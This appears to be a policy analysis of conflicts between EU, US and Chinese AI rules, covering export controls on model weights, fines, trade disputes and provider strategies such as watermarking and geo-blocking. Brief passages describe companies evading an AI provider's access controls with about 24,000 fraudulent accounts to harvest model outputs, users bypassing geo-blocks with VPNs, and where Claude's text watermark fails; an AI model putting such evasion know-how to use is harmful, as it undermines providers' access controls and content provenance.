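In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened another case against DeepSeek, this time because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent facts. This suggests that the service had not really left Italy. DeepSeek had denied in January that it was subject to European law, but within a year it was negotiating with the authority, which closed the case after the company committed to clearer warnings. DeepSeek cooperated sooner in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025, appointed a representative and returned to the app stores in April.

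### Why downloaded weights are hard to control

Closing accounts and blocking websites don't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. The Commission could order Dujuan, the Chinese provider, to recall an open-weight model, and Dujuan could take down its own download page, but neither could delete the copies on other people's machines. A fine might deter Dujuan from publishing the next model.

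Regulators can still act against companies that host or use the model, and this is more effective when the model is large. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, the 2.5 trillion parameters of Dujuan's model take up 1,250 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 16 chips. Few people own that many, and most users would have to rent them from a cloud company that a regulator can find.

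Larkspur's 50-billion-parameter student model would take up 25 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics card in a home computer. If Larkspur published the model, a regulator could make websites remove the file and forbid businesses from using it, but could do very little about private users.

### Why export controls are easier to enforce

An export control usually applies to a company in the regulator's own country. If Larkspur sent controlled weights abroad without a licence, American officials could search its offices, seize its money and prosecute its managers. A wilful breach of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. MOFCOM is in a similar position with Dujuan, whose staff and servers are in Hangzhou. Neither government needs a foreign court's help, and both can act before the weights leave the country.

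Distance helps explain why Anthropic switched off two models within hours of a letter from the US Commerce Department, while the European Commission spent the autumn asking questions. It is only part of the explanation, because the EU would have to take much the same procedural steps against a French provider.

Export controls lose much of this advantage once a copy is abroad, because American officials then have the same difficulty enforcing their rules that European officials have in California. They might not notice if a foreign company passed the weights on, since copying a file involves no physical shipment for customs to inspect.

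### Does it matter if a fine goes unpaid?

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is a clear example of a provider that ignores foreign fines. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total for collecting photographs of people from the internet. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it, and appears not to have paid. It has no office in the EU and had no significant European business that the regulators could threaten.

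Most frontier providers want to keep serving a country even when its regulator acts against them. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company had a representative in the EU but no office there. It could have ignored the order, as DeepSeek later tried to do. Instead it closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, improved its privacy notices and age checks, and reopened the service four weeks later. Google, Apple and Meta have likewise stayed in Europe despite European Commission fines of hundreds of millions of euros or more.

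Suppose Larkspur earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion in the EU. The largest fine under Article 101 would be €300 million, or 15% of one year's EU sales. If Larkspur refused to pay, it would risk losing the remaining 85% and all its EU sales in later years. It would probably pay, or keep selling while it appealed.

If Larkspur's European sales were only €50 million a year, the same fine would equal six years of sales there, and Larkspur might leave Europe without paying. Because the limit on fines depends on worldwide turnover, a fine can be largest relative to European sales for large companies that do little business in Europe, and these companies also have the least reason to stay.

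Removal from the market is a stronger threat to a provider with many European customers, but it would also harm those customers. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but advises companies that build on these models to plan for one and to test a second provider in advance. If enough of them did, the Commission could order a recall with less disruption, and providers would have more reason to take its warnings seriously.

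## What happens when two governments' rules conflict?

When two governments regulate the same model, its provider can usually obey both, though this may raise its costs or reduce its sales. Occasionally it cannot obey one rule without breaking the other. A dispute can also be purely political, when a government objects to another country regulating its companies even though they could comply.

Courts define a true conflict narrowly. In *Hartford Fire*, a 1993 case about London insurers, the US Supreme Court saw no conflict as long as a company could comply with both countries' laws. The EU's Court of Justice also found no conflict in the 1988 wood pulp case, because American law allowed the exporters to coordinate their prices but did not require it. By this test, the EU's rules on copyright opt-outs do not conflict with American law. No US law requires Larkspur to train on a novel whose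 publisher has opted out, so Larkspur can comply with both US and EU law by leaving the novel out.

OpenAI came closer to a true conflict in May 2025, when a judge in New York ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even where privacy laws might require deletion. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the conversations as evidence. EU data protection law lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, so OpenAI could argue that following the order didn't break that law. It is less clear that this exception covers millions of conversations unrelated to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

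| Conflict | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU access to a model under US or Chinese export control | Incompatible unless the exporting country gives permission | Hypothetical |
| US order to bar foreigners, against European privacy and discrimination law | Partly incompatible | The order happened; a European case is hypothetical |
| Sudden cut-off, against contracts abroad | Incompatible while the cut-off lasts | The cut-off happened; a European case is hypothetical |
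| EU disclosure of training data, against Chinese secrecy law | Usually compatible at a cost | EU requests are pending; a refusal on secrecy grounds is hypothetical |
| US objections to EU digital rules | Political | Happened, and continuing |

### EU access to a model under export control

The European Commission can demand documents about a model, access to it and its weights. A Californian provider can normally comply without an export licence, because the US control list no longer has an entry for weights. It would need one if the Commerce Department had sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Such a letter would restrict a Commission official's access to the model in San Francisco as well as in Brussels, because Anthropic's letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States.

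The Commission could appoint an American as its independent expert, and she could test the model in California without exporting anything. But if her report explained how the model breaks into networks, she might need a licence to send it to Brussels.

The EU's attempts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model were similar but involved no legal conflict, because the EU was asking for voluntary access. Anthropic had given an earlier version to selected partners in April 2026. By May the Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. EU officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI did give the Commission access to a new model.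 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos as well, IAPP reports.

Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use the model. But on 1 July, the day after the US lifted its controls, the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). *Anthropic Mythos Model*, an article on the trade website TeckNexus, reports that the Commission was told to seek American permission first. The article is a weak source for an important claim, especially since BIS's published advice before June was that remote use is generally not an export.

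The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complains that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and wants the AI Office to be able to test models' cyberattack abilities itself. The powers the Commission gained in August would not have fully solved ENISA's problem. They let the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but they do not entitle ENISA to use the model to find weaknesses in European networks.

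China's draft export list would create a similar conflict over weights but not over API access. Dujuan could let EU officials test its restricted model through an API served from Hangzhou, because the commerce ministry does not count API use as an export. If the officials asked for the weights, Dujuan would need a licence to send them.

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance who may test a model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (2026) in September that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access. She said the EU was discussing it with the other G7 members. The White House does not plan to publish its framework, which will make the two harder to align.

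### Orders that exclude foreigners

To obey the June order without closing the service to everyone, Anthropic would have had to find out each user's citizenship or immigration status. For users in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for collecting such data. A legal obligation can be that ground, but only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American order does not count.

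Anthropic would probably have had to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead and show that the checks were necessary and proportionate. That would be easier to show for a hacking model with a few hundred users than for a popular chatbot. The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, but not to data about nationality. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

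Anthropic published a change to its privacy policy on 8 June, to take effect on 8 July, according to ConductAtlas, which compares versions of companies' policies. HSF Kramer says the new version allows Anthropic to collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably" to comply with the order. But the order came four days after Anthropic published the change, so the dates do not support that explanation.

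The change was also too limited to carry out the order. Anthropic's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions checks of age or identity but not nationality. The change applies only to consumer accounts, not to business customers or developers who use the API. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would check only a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A passport would show a user's nationality, but an ordinary Californian driving licence would not. The policy may therefore make it easier for Anthropic to sort some users by nationality, but it was probably not a response to the June order.

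Discrimination law is a further obstacle. A 2018 EU regulation on geo-blocking forbids traders to treat customers in the EU differently because of their nationality. It allows a refusal that EU law or a member state's law requires, but has no exception for the law of a country outside the EU. If Larkspur served an American living in Berlin but turned away her German neighbour, the neighbour would have a plausible complaint. French criminal law also forbids refusing someone a service because of the nation they belong to. In Britain, where the law on race discrimination covers nationality, an employer that let only the Americans in its London office use a model could face claims from their colleagues.

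No European authority appears to have acted on any of these grounds over the June order. Anthropic avoided treating its customers differently from one another by shutting out everyone.

American arms export rules caused the same problem for foreign defence companies, which had to keep employees of certain nationalities away from US technology. In 2011, after years of complaints that this violated discrimination laws in Canada, Europe and elsewhere, the State Department began allowing companies to screen staff for ties to prohibited countries instead. The Commerce Department did something similar on 26 June 2026, when it let approved organisations give employees of any nationality access to Mythos 5. An order that names trusted organisations is much easier to reconcile with European law than one that requires a provider to screen people by nationality.

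### Cut-offs and contracts abroad

A provider that switches off a model on American orders may break its contracts abroad, and some of its customers have their own duties to keep operating. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to be able to leave a technology supplier without serious disruption. A bank's contract with a supplier for an important function must include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. If Larkspur had promised a German bank a six-month transition and an American order gave it 90 minutes to switch off the model, Larkspur could not comply with both.

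The bank might sue Larkspur for damages in a German court. Larkspur would first point to any clause in the contract that excuses it when a government forbids the service. If there were none, the court could still consider the order. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may treat another country's mandatory rule as a fact, even when it cannot apply that rule as law. The German judge could therefore find that the order made it impossible for Larkspur to perform the contract.

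A Dutch court reached the opposite result in 1982. The United States had forbidden American companies' foreign subsidiaries to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The court, in The Hague, ordered one such subsidiary, Sensor, to deliver its goods to a French customer anyway, because Sensor was a Dutch company and the court saw no valid basis for American jurisdiction over the sale. Larkspur's case is fairly easy to distinguish from Sensor's, since Larkspur is an American company and can switch off its model from California. A provider that served Europe through a Dublin subsidiary, with its own copy of the weights in Ireland, would be closer to Sensor's position.

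No European court appears to have ruled on a customer's claim over the June cut-off. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit challenges the US government's order and does not seek damages from Anthropic. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

IAPP argues that the cut-off was probably not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. On this view, the government singled out foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and Americans lost access too. This explanation fits the public evidence, but a hospital that needed the model that week would find little reassurance in it. Brookings, the Washington think tank, compares the likely damage to trust with that caused by the 2013 leaks about American surveillance. President Obama had reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed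 people elsewhere and led some foreign customers to seek alternatives to American technology.

### Training data from China

In the Commission's template for the public summary of training data, providers list the main datasets and, for content collected from the web, generally the top 10% of sites by volume. They do not have to disclose the data itself. Slaughter and May name the disclosure of commercially sensitive material as one of the controversies over the rules for general-purpose AI, but a provider that trained on ordinary websites can publish the summary without revealing a secret that the state protects.

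The problem is harder if Dujuan trained its model on data that a Chinese regulator classes as important, such as detailed maps of power lines. If Dujuan sold API access to German customers, it would have to describe the data publicly. It might satisfy both governments with a general phrase such as "licensed infrastructure data", but if even the dataset's existence were a state secret, Dujuan could not lawfully publish an honest summary.

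A direct request from the AI Office would be harder still. China's Data Security Law forbids people and organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Authorities can fine violators up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or 5 million yuan in serious cases, and can also suspend their business. No court seems to have decided whether the AI Office is such a body, but the Chinese term for law enforcement also covers administrative regulators, so Dujuan would be wise to assume it is.

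The EU can impose a much larger fine, but Dujuan's managers live in Hangzhou, and leaking state secrets is a crime in China. They would almost certainly obey Beijing first. The AI Act's confidentiality rules might ease their worries about competitors seeing the documents, but Chinese secrecy law addresses disclosure to the foreign officials who would read them.

None of the Chinese companies that have received requests under the AI Act has publicly refused on these grounds. The Chinese government may also approve a disclosure, especially if a Chinese company would otherwise lose its European customers.

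### Blocking laws, compulsion, comity and licences

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey specified foreign laws. The EU's dates from 1996 and covers a list of American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It lets EU companies recover losses those sanctions cause them. Companies can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if refusing would cause serious harm. American export controls on AI are not on the list, though the Commission could try to add them.

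Adding them might harm European companies more than the US government. In a 2021 case, an Iranian bank sued Telekom Deutschland for ending its telephone contracts in Germany. The company's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States and had reason to fear American penalties. The EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered the company to act. It also held that German judges had to consider whether the consequences for the company would be disproportionate. A similar ban for AI would put a provider's Dublin subsidiary in the same position, but the statute would not apply to its parent in California, which controls the model.

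China's laws are broader. Under rules issued in 2021, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can order people and companies in China not to comply with a foreign law that improperly restricts their dealings with a third country. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, bars anyone from helping to carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue.

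That law could soon affect companies that rent out chips. Suppose a Singaporean company that also has a data centre in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100 chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to continue such a lease after 17 February 2027. If the company ended the lease to comply, the Chinese group could sue it in China for helping to carry out a discriminatory measure.

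MOFCOM can also retaliate directly. In July 2026 the EU put 14 Chinese and Hong Kong organisations on a sanctions list, and China responded by adding 14 European ones to its export control list, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. Foreigners may not supply the listed European organisations with dual-use goods of Chinese origin from anywhere in the world. Such a ban would cover AI models only if China listed them as dual-use items.

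A company can also defend itself by arguing that a foreign government compelled it to break the law. American courts have accepted this defence in a few competition cases, usually when the conduct took place in the foreign country and the company had no choice. A company can make a related argument by appealing to comity, which means asking the court to hold back out of respect for another state.

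The main recent example of comity involves vitamin C. American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A jury still found against the manufacturers, and the court awarded about $147 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should respectfully consider a foreign government's statement about its own law but do not have to accept it. Three years later an appeals court dismissed the case on grounds of comity because it found that the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws.

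A licence is usually more useful to a provider than an argument based on a blocking statute, foreign compulsion or comity, because it removes the conflict instead of leaving a judge to decide who should bear the consequences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June worked like a licence for the approved users of Mythos 5. There appears to be no reported case in which a provider has used any of the other three in a dispute over access to a frontier model.

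### The US campaign against EU digital rules

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the AI Act and the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which it considered too burdensome (The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025)). According to PYMNTS, the United States asked the EU to pause the Act's phased introduction until it had addressed the American objections, and offered to send technical experts. The reports mention no tariff or other penalty for refusing.

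The Commission confirmed receiving the letter but did not pause the rules, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. American companies were less hostile than their government. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an AI Office official who saw no change in the companies' attitude to the code since Trump took office. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but that is not clear evidence of American influence, because the technical standards companies needed were also late.

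Most of the trade threats concern other laws, especially the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat their competitors. When the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, the White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion" and warned that it would treat such extraterritorial rules as trade barriers (Digital Watch's *White House condemns EU fines on Apple and Meta*). Velliet (2026), of the French institute IFRI, finds that American criticism has since expanded beyond accusations of protectionism to include allegations of censorship and attacks on the EU's democratic legitimacy.

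In December 2025 the US trade office threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European companies, according to Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax*. The possible targets included Siemens, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The office objected to Europe's digital taxes and regulations in general, so an AI company could have faced fees or restrictions over rules that have little to do with AI.

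The dispute grew in July 2026. Twenty-five members of Congress asked Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's digital rules, aimed at the DMA and the Digital Services Act (The Next Web, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On 23 July, the EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He wrote that America was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

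The announcement did not formally open a case. According to the research company TrendForce (2026), the trade office must normally publish a notice and consult affected companies before deciding on tariffs. The tariffs can fall on industries outside the dispute, so Washington could respond to a fine on a chatbot provider with a tariff on cars. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* mentions reviving a dormant investigation from Trump's first term into digital taxes as a quicker route. It is unclear whether the trade office opened the new case in the following months.

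The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed the offer of talks but said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy", according to Euronews (2026). The two sides had already begun discussing the DMA in the spring. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends an investigation only if those talks fail.

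On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). This time the dispute was about industrial overproduction. The Commission rejected that accusation and asked Washington to keep to the agreed 15% tariff limit, according to HuffPost Greece.

There is no report of the United States citing the AI Act as its reason for imposing or formally threatening a tariff. That could change if the Commission fined an American AI provider, since the United States has responded immediately to the Commission's fines under the DMA. The Commission would then have to decide whether enforcing the Act was worth the risk to European exporters.

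### One week at Larkspur

In a hypothetical case, the US Commerce Department tells Larkspur on Monday that it needs a licence before any foreigner can use its dense model. On Thursday the European Commission gives Larkspur two weeks to provide access to the same model so that it can evaluate the systemic risks.

Larkspur has to deal with Monday's order first. Its customers are all abroad and it cannot check their citizenship, so it switches off the model. The Canadian engineer in California loses access too, because she is not a permanent resident. If Larkspur earns €10 billion a year and all of it depends on this model, the shutdown costs about €27 million a day.

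Larkspur still has copies of the weights in Ireland and Singapore. It should take them offline and tell the Commerce Department where they are. Once the Commission's request arrives, Larkspur should not delete the Irish copy without telling the Commission, since that could look like an attempt to obstruct the evaluation.

Larkspur then has several ways to respond to the Commission.

| Option | Risk in the United States | Risk in the EU |
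|---|---|---|
| Give the Commission access at once | For a wilful breach, up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million | None from this request |
| Refuse and cite the American order | None | A fine of up to €300 million |
| Supply unrestricted documents and apply for a licence | Low, if lawyers check each document first | A smaller risk of a fine if the deadline passes |
| Offer tests by an American expert in California | Her report may need a licence | The Commission may reject the offer |
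| Challenge the order in an American court | Legal costs and worse relations with officials | The deadline will probably pass before a ruling |
| Withdraw the model from the EU for good | None | Lost sales, and possible fines for earlier breaches |

Larkspur should apply for a licence that names the AI Office and ask the Commission for more time. Meanwhile, it can send the Commission its safety policies and any test results that contain no controlled technology. It can also offer the tests in California and challenge the order in court, since neither prevents it from seeking a licence.

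The licence might not come quickly. Anthropic waited two weeks for its first exemptions, and according to Mayer Brown, the outside organisations that received Mythos 5 were all American and run or defend critical infrastructure. A foreign regulator would be a new kind of applicant. Two weeks without sales would cost Larkspur about €380 million, more than the largest fine the Commission could impose for refusing access, so Larkspur's priority would be to get the American order lifted.

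The Commission also has good reasons to be patient. It can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent failure, and the fine must be proportionate. Larkspur could argue in the EU's courts that it had done everything American law allowed. The evaluation is less urgent while nobody in Europe can use the model.

The Commission would have less reason to wait if the Commerce Department let selected German banks use the model again but still refused to let EU officials test it. Larkspur would be selling a model in Europe that the European regulator could not inspect. The Commission could reasonably ask Larkspur to withdraw the model until the officials had access, and Larkspur could comply without breaking American law.

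## How do providers adapt to conflicting rules?

Most providers try to avoid a conflict like Larkspur's by deciding in advance where to offer a model and in what form. They use five main strategies, and large companies often combine several.

| Strategy | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide standard | Anthropic watermarks text everywhere to meet an EU rule | Customers elsewhere get a feature they didn't ask for | Fails if another country forbids what the standard requires |
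| Separate versions by country | Apple plans to use a Chinese model for its AI features in China | Two models to test and maintain | Users in different countries get different answers |
| Delayed or withheld release | Apple kept its new Siri off iPhones in the EU | Lost sales | Competitors can fill the gap |
| Blocking by location or ownership | Anthropic refuses companies under Chinese control | Lost sales | People use VPNs and false accounts |
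| Local hosting | OpenAI and SAP planned a service for German public bodies | Extra computing capacity | The provider's home government keeps its authority |

### Rules on the model and rules on the service

How hard each strategy is to carry out depends largely on which part of the product a rule affects. Providers can easily vary the service around a model from country to country. If South Korea requires a notice that a chatbot uses AI, Larkspur can show it only to users there. It can do the same with age checks and complaint forms.

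Following different rules in different countries is far more expensive when the rules affect the model itself. Suppose Larkspur wanted one version of its dense model trained without the works of publishers that had opted out under EU law, and another trained with those works included. The second training run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 84 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $170 million.

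Running two versions also needs more chips than running one. Suppose German customers keep 10,000 chips busy during their working day and 2,000 at night, and Korean customers do the same. Their working days barely overlap, so a single model could serve both groups with about 12,000 chips. Two versions on separate chips would need 20,000. Slaughter and May describe serving different models in different regions as "often prohibitively compute-intensive".

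Many requirements fall between these extremes, because a provider can fine-tune a copy of a model or change its filters for much less than a new training run costs. Apple plans to use Alibaba's Qwen in China, which avoids adapting a model at all because Alibaba already works under Chinese content rules. But Apple then has to check that each feature works with Qwen as well as with the models it uses elsewhere.

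### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

When the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, Anthropic chose a single worldwide standard. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one published by Google DeepMind. A language model often has several next words that would fit equally well, and normally a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words to determine the choice. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write it. The method works poorly on short passages, and on code or arithmetic, where there is often only one right answer.

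By early December the watermark covered 19 models, including several released before August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark also appears when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six of the older models, text may not carry a reliable mark if a developer changes certain settings. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers cannot turn the watermark off.

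Anthropic says it applies the watermark globally because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Slaughter and May suspect that the cost of running regional versions was one reason. However, the watermark changes how the system picks words, not the model's weights, so one copy of the model could in principle produce both marked and unmarked text. More likely, the difficulty is that Anthropic can't tell where people will use the text. A developer in Texas may be building an app for Spain, and the AI Act can cover output used in the EU wherever the system runs. Anthropic is still looking at other approaches, so the global watermark may not be permanent.

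According to Slaughter and May, some users were angry that an EU rule could affect Claude's choice of words at all, and feared that software would label their own writing as AI-generated if Claude had lightly edited it. Anthropic replied that a proofread text contains few words that Claude chose, perhaps too few to detect. It also cited a Google test in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

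Other providers responded differently to the same rule. In August, Search Engine Journal reported that Google marked text from its Gemini app and website, while OpenAI listed images and audio, but not text, among the formats it marked.

### Does the Brussels effect apply to frontier models?

Anthropic's watermark is an example of the Brussels effect, a term that Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford has used since 2012. EU rules can spread without any other government adopting them, because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard than several different ones. Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* gives five conditions for this, and frontier models meet some of them better than others.

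- Market size: companies must want to stay in the market. The EU has about 450 million people, so most providers would lose more by leaving than by complying.
- Regulatory capacity: the regulator needs expertise and the power to punish. The Commission can impose large fines but had not fined any model provider under the AI Act by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.
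- Strict rules: a company that meets the EU's standard should thereby satisfy most other countries. This is roughly true of copyright opt-outs and watermarks. It isn't true of hacking abilities, over which the United States briefly barred foreigners from two models, or of political content, where China is stricter.
- Inelastic targets: the people or activity that the rule protects must not be able to move away easily. The AI Act meets this condition because it depends on where the users are, and Larkspur can't move its German customers to Singapore.
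- Non-divisibility: it must be difficult or expensive to treat the EU separately. This is true of training, but not of notices or launch dates.

The fifth condition distinguishes the cases best. The Brussels effect should be strong for rules about training and weak for rules about the service. Copyright would be the best test, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a provider left a novel out of its training data because of EU law, an American lawsuit or a licensing dispute. The watermark is a weaker test because it is technically easy to add.

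Slaughter and May call the evidence so far "mixed". They see similarities to the AI Act in South Korea's law and a Brazilian bill. Bradford treats such copying by legislators as a second form of the Brussels effect, and it can happen even when companies keep separate versions. But Slaughter and May think the AI Act could lose influence as attention turns to outside testing of models before release, because the Act generally leaves testing to providers.

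### Who signed the EU code of practice?

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers a standard way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed all of it as of September 2026. The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias are French, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are German, and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb are Italian. The other five are Cohere, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

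xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. In July 2025 it said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories.

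Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond" the Act (Kroet, 2025, for Euronews). Slaughter and May's analysis supports the second objection, finding that the EU's AI codes appear to exceed the Act's requirements in many areas. Meta did sign the separate code on marking AI content in 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

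Providers that refuse to sign the EU code of practice must still follow the law. When the first companies signed, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory may therefore accept extra work and still have to defend itself if something goes wrong.

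### Late releases in Europe

Companies usually blame late European releases on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the AI Act or data protection law (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The best evidence on the actual causes comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%.

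The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

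The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. Even in 2024, the delay to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was only partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but developers could use it through the API on the same day as Americans.

New products built around models can still arrive late. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer Siri AI, its new assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires Apple to give rival assistants equal access to the devices. Apple said this would expose users' data without proper safeguards. It had proposed launching Siri AI first and then adding a secure go-between for rival assistants over 18 months, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

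Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching the product and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. He called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports that Apple and the European Commission were still in dispute in August, when the Commission published an account that differs from Apple's. Both accounts indicate that Apple wanted to launch Siri AI on iOS 27 in the EU before giving competitors full access, and that the Commission refused. The DMA was therefore a real cause of the delay, although Apple could have launched with equal access from the start. The AI Act and privacy law are less likely causes, because Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* promised Europeans the same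 assistant on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset.

The cause of the delay is less clear for Muse, Meta's AI agent. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December. Meta's record makes a regulatory cause plausible, but translation or technical work could also explain the three-month gap.

Meta also uses licences to keep some open-weight models out of Europe. According to the think tank CEPA, in 2024 it withheld a multimodal Llama model (one that handles images as well as text) and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The April 2025 licence terms for Llama 4 still gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models. But Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that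 wants to keep a model off the EU market has to exclude such products too, so these terms may not exempt Meta from the AI Act.

### Blocking by location and by ownership

Blocking a country's users by their internet addresses takes little effort but is easy to get around. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were using VPNs to reach AI tools that companies had withheld, and that guides to reaching OpenAI's video generator Sora had spread online.

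In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. That wording covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Anthropic's models to help build competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

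A government would need a ground under international law to regulate a Swedish company because of its Chinese owner. Anthropic can refuse to serve that company without such a ground because it is only choosing its customers, although competition or discrimination law may limit that choice. A customer it turns away cannot apply for a licence or appeal to an official. The US government has applied a similar ownership test to exports of advanced chips since October 2023.

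Customers can hide their ownership as well as their location. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could close the accounts once it found them, but it couldn't recover the answers already collected. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would slow down honest customers and require collecting more personal data.

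### Hosting in the customer's country

Some customers want a model to run in their own country, usually to keep sensitive data there. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, planned for 2026. An SAP subsidiary would run it in Germany on Microsoft's cloud technology.

Local hosting costs more because the provider can't send requests to whichever data centre has spare capacity. Anthropic introduced a US-only processing option in February 2026 and charged 10% extra for it.

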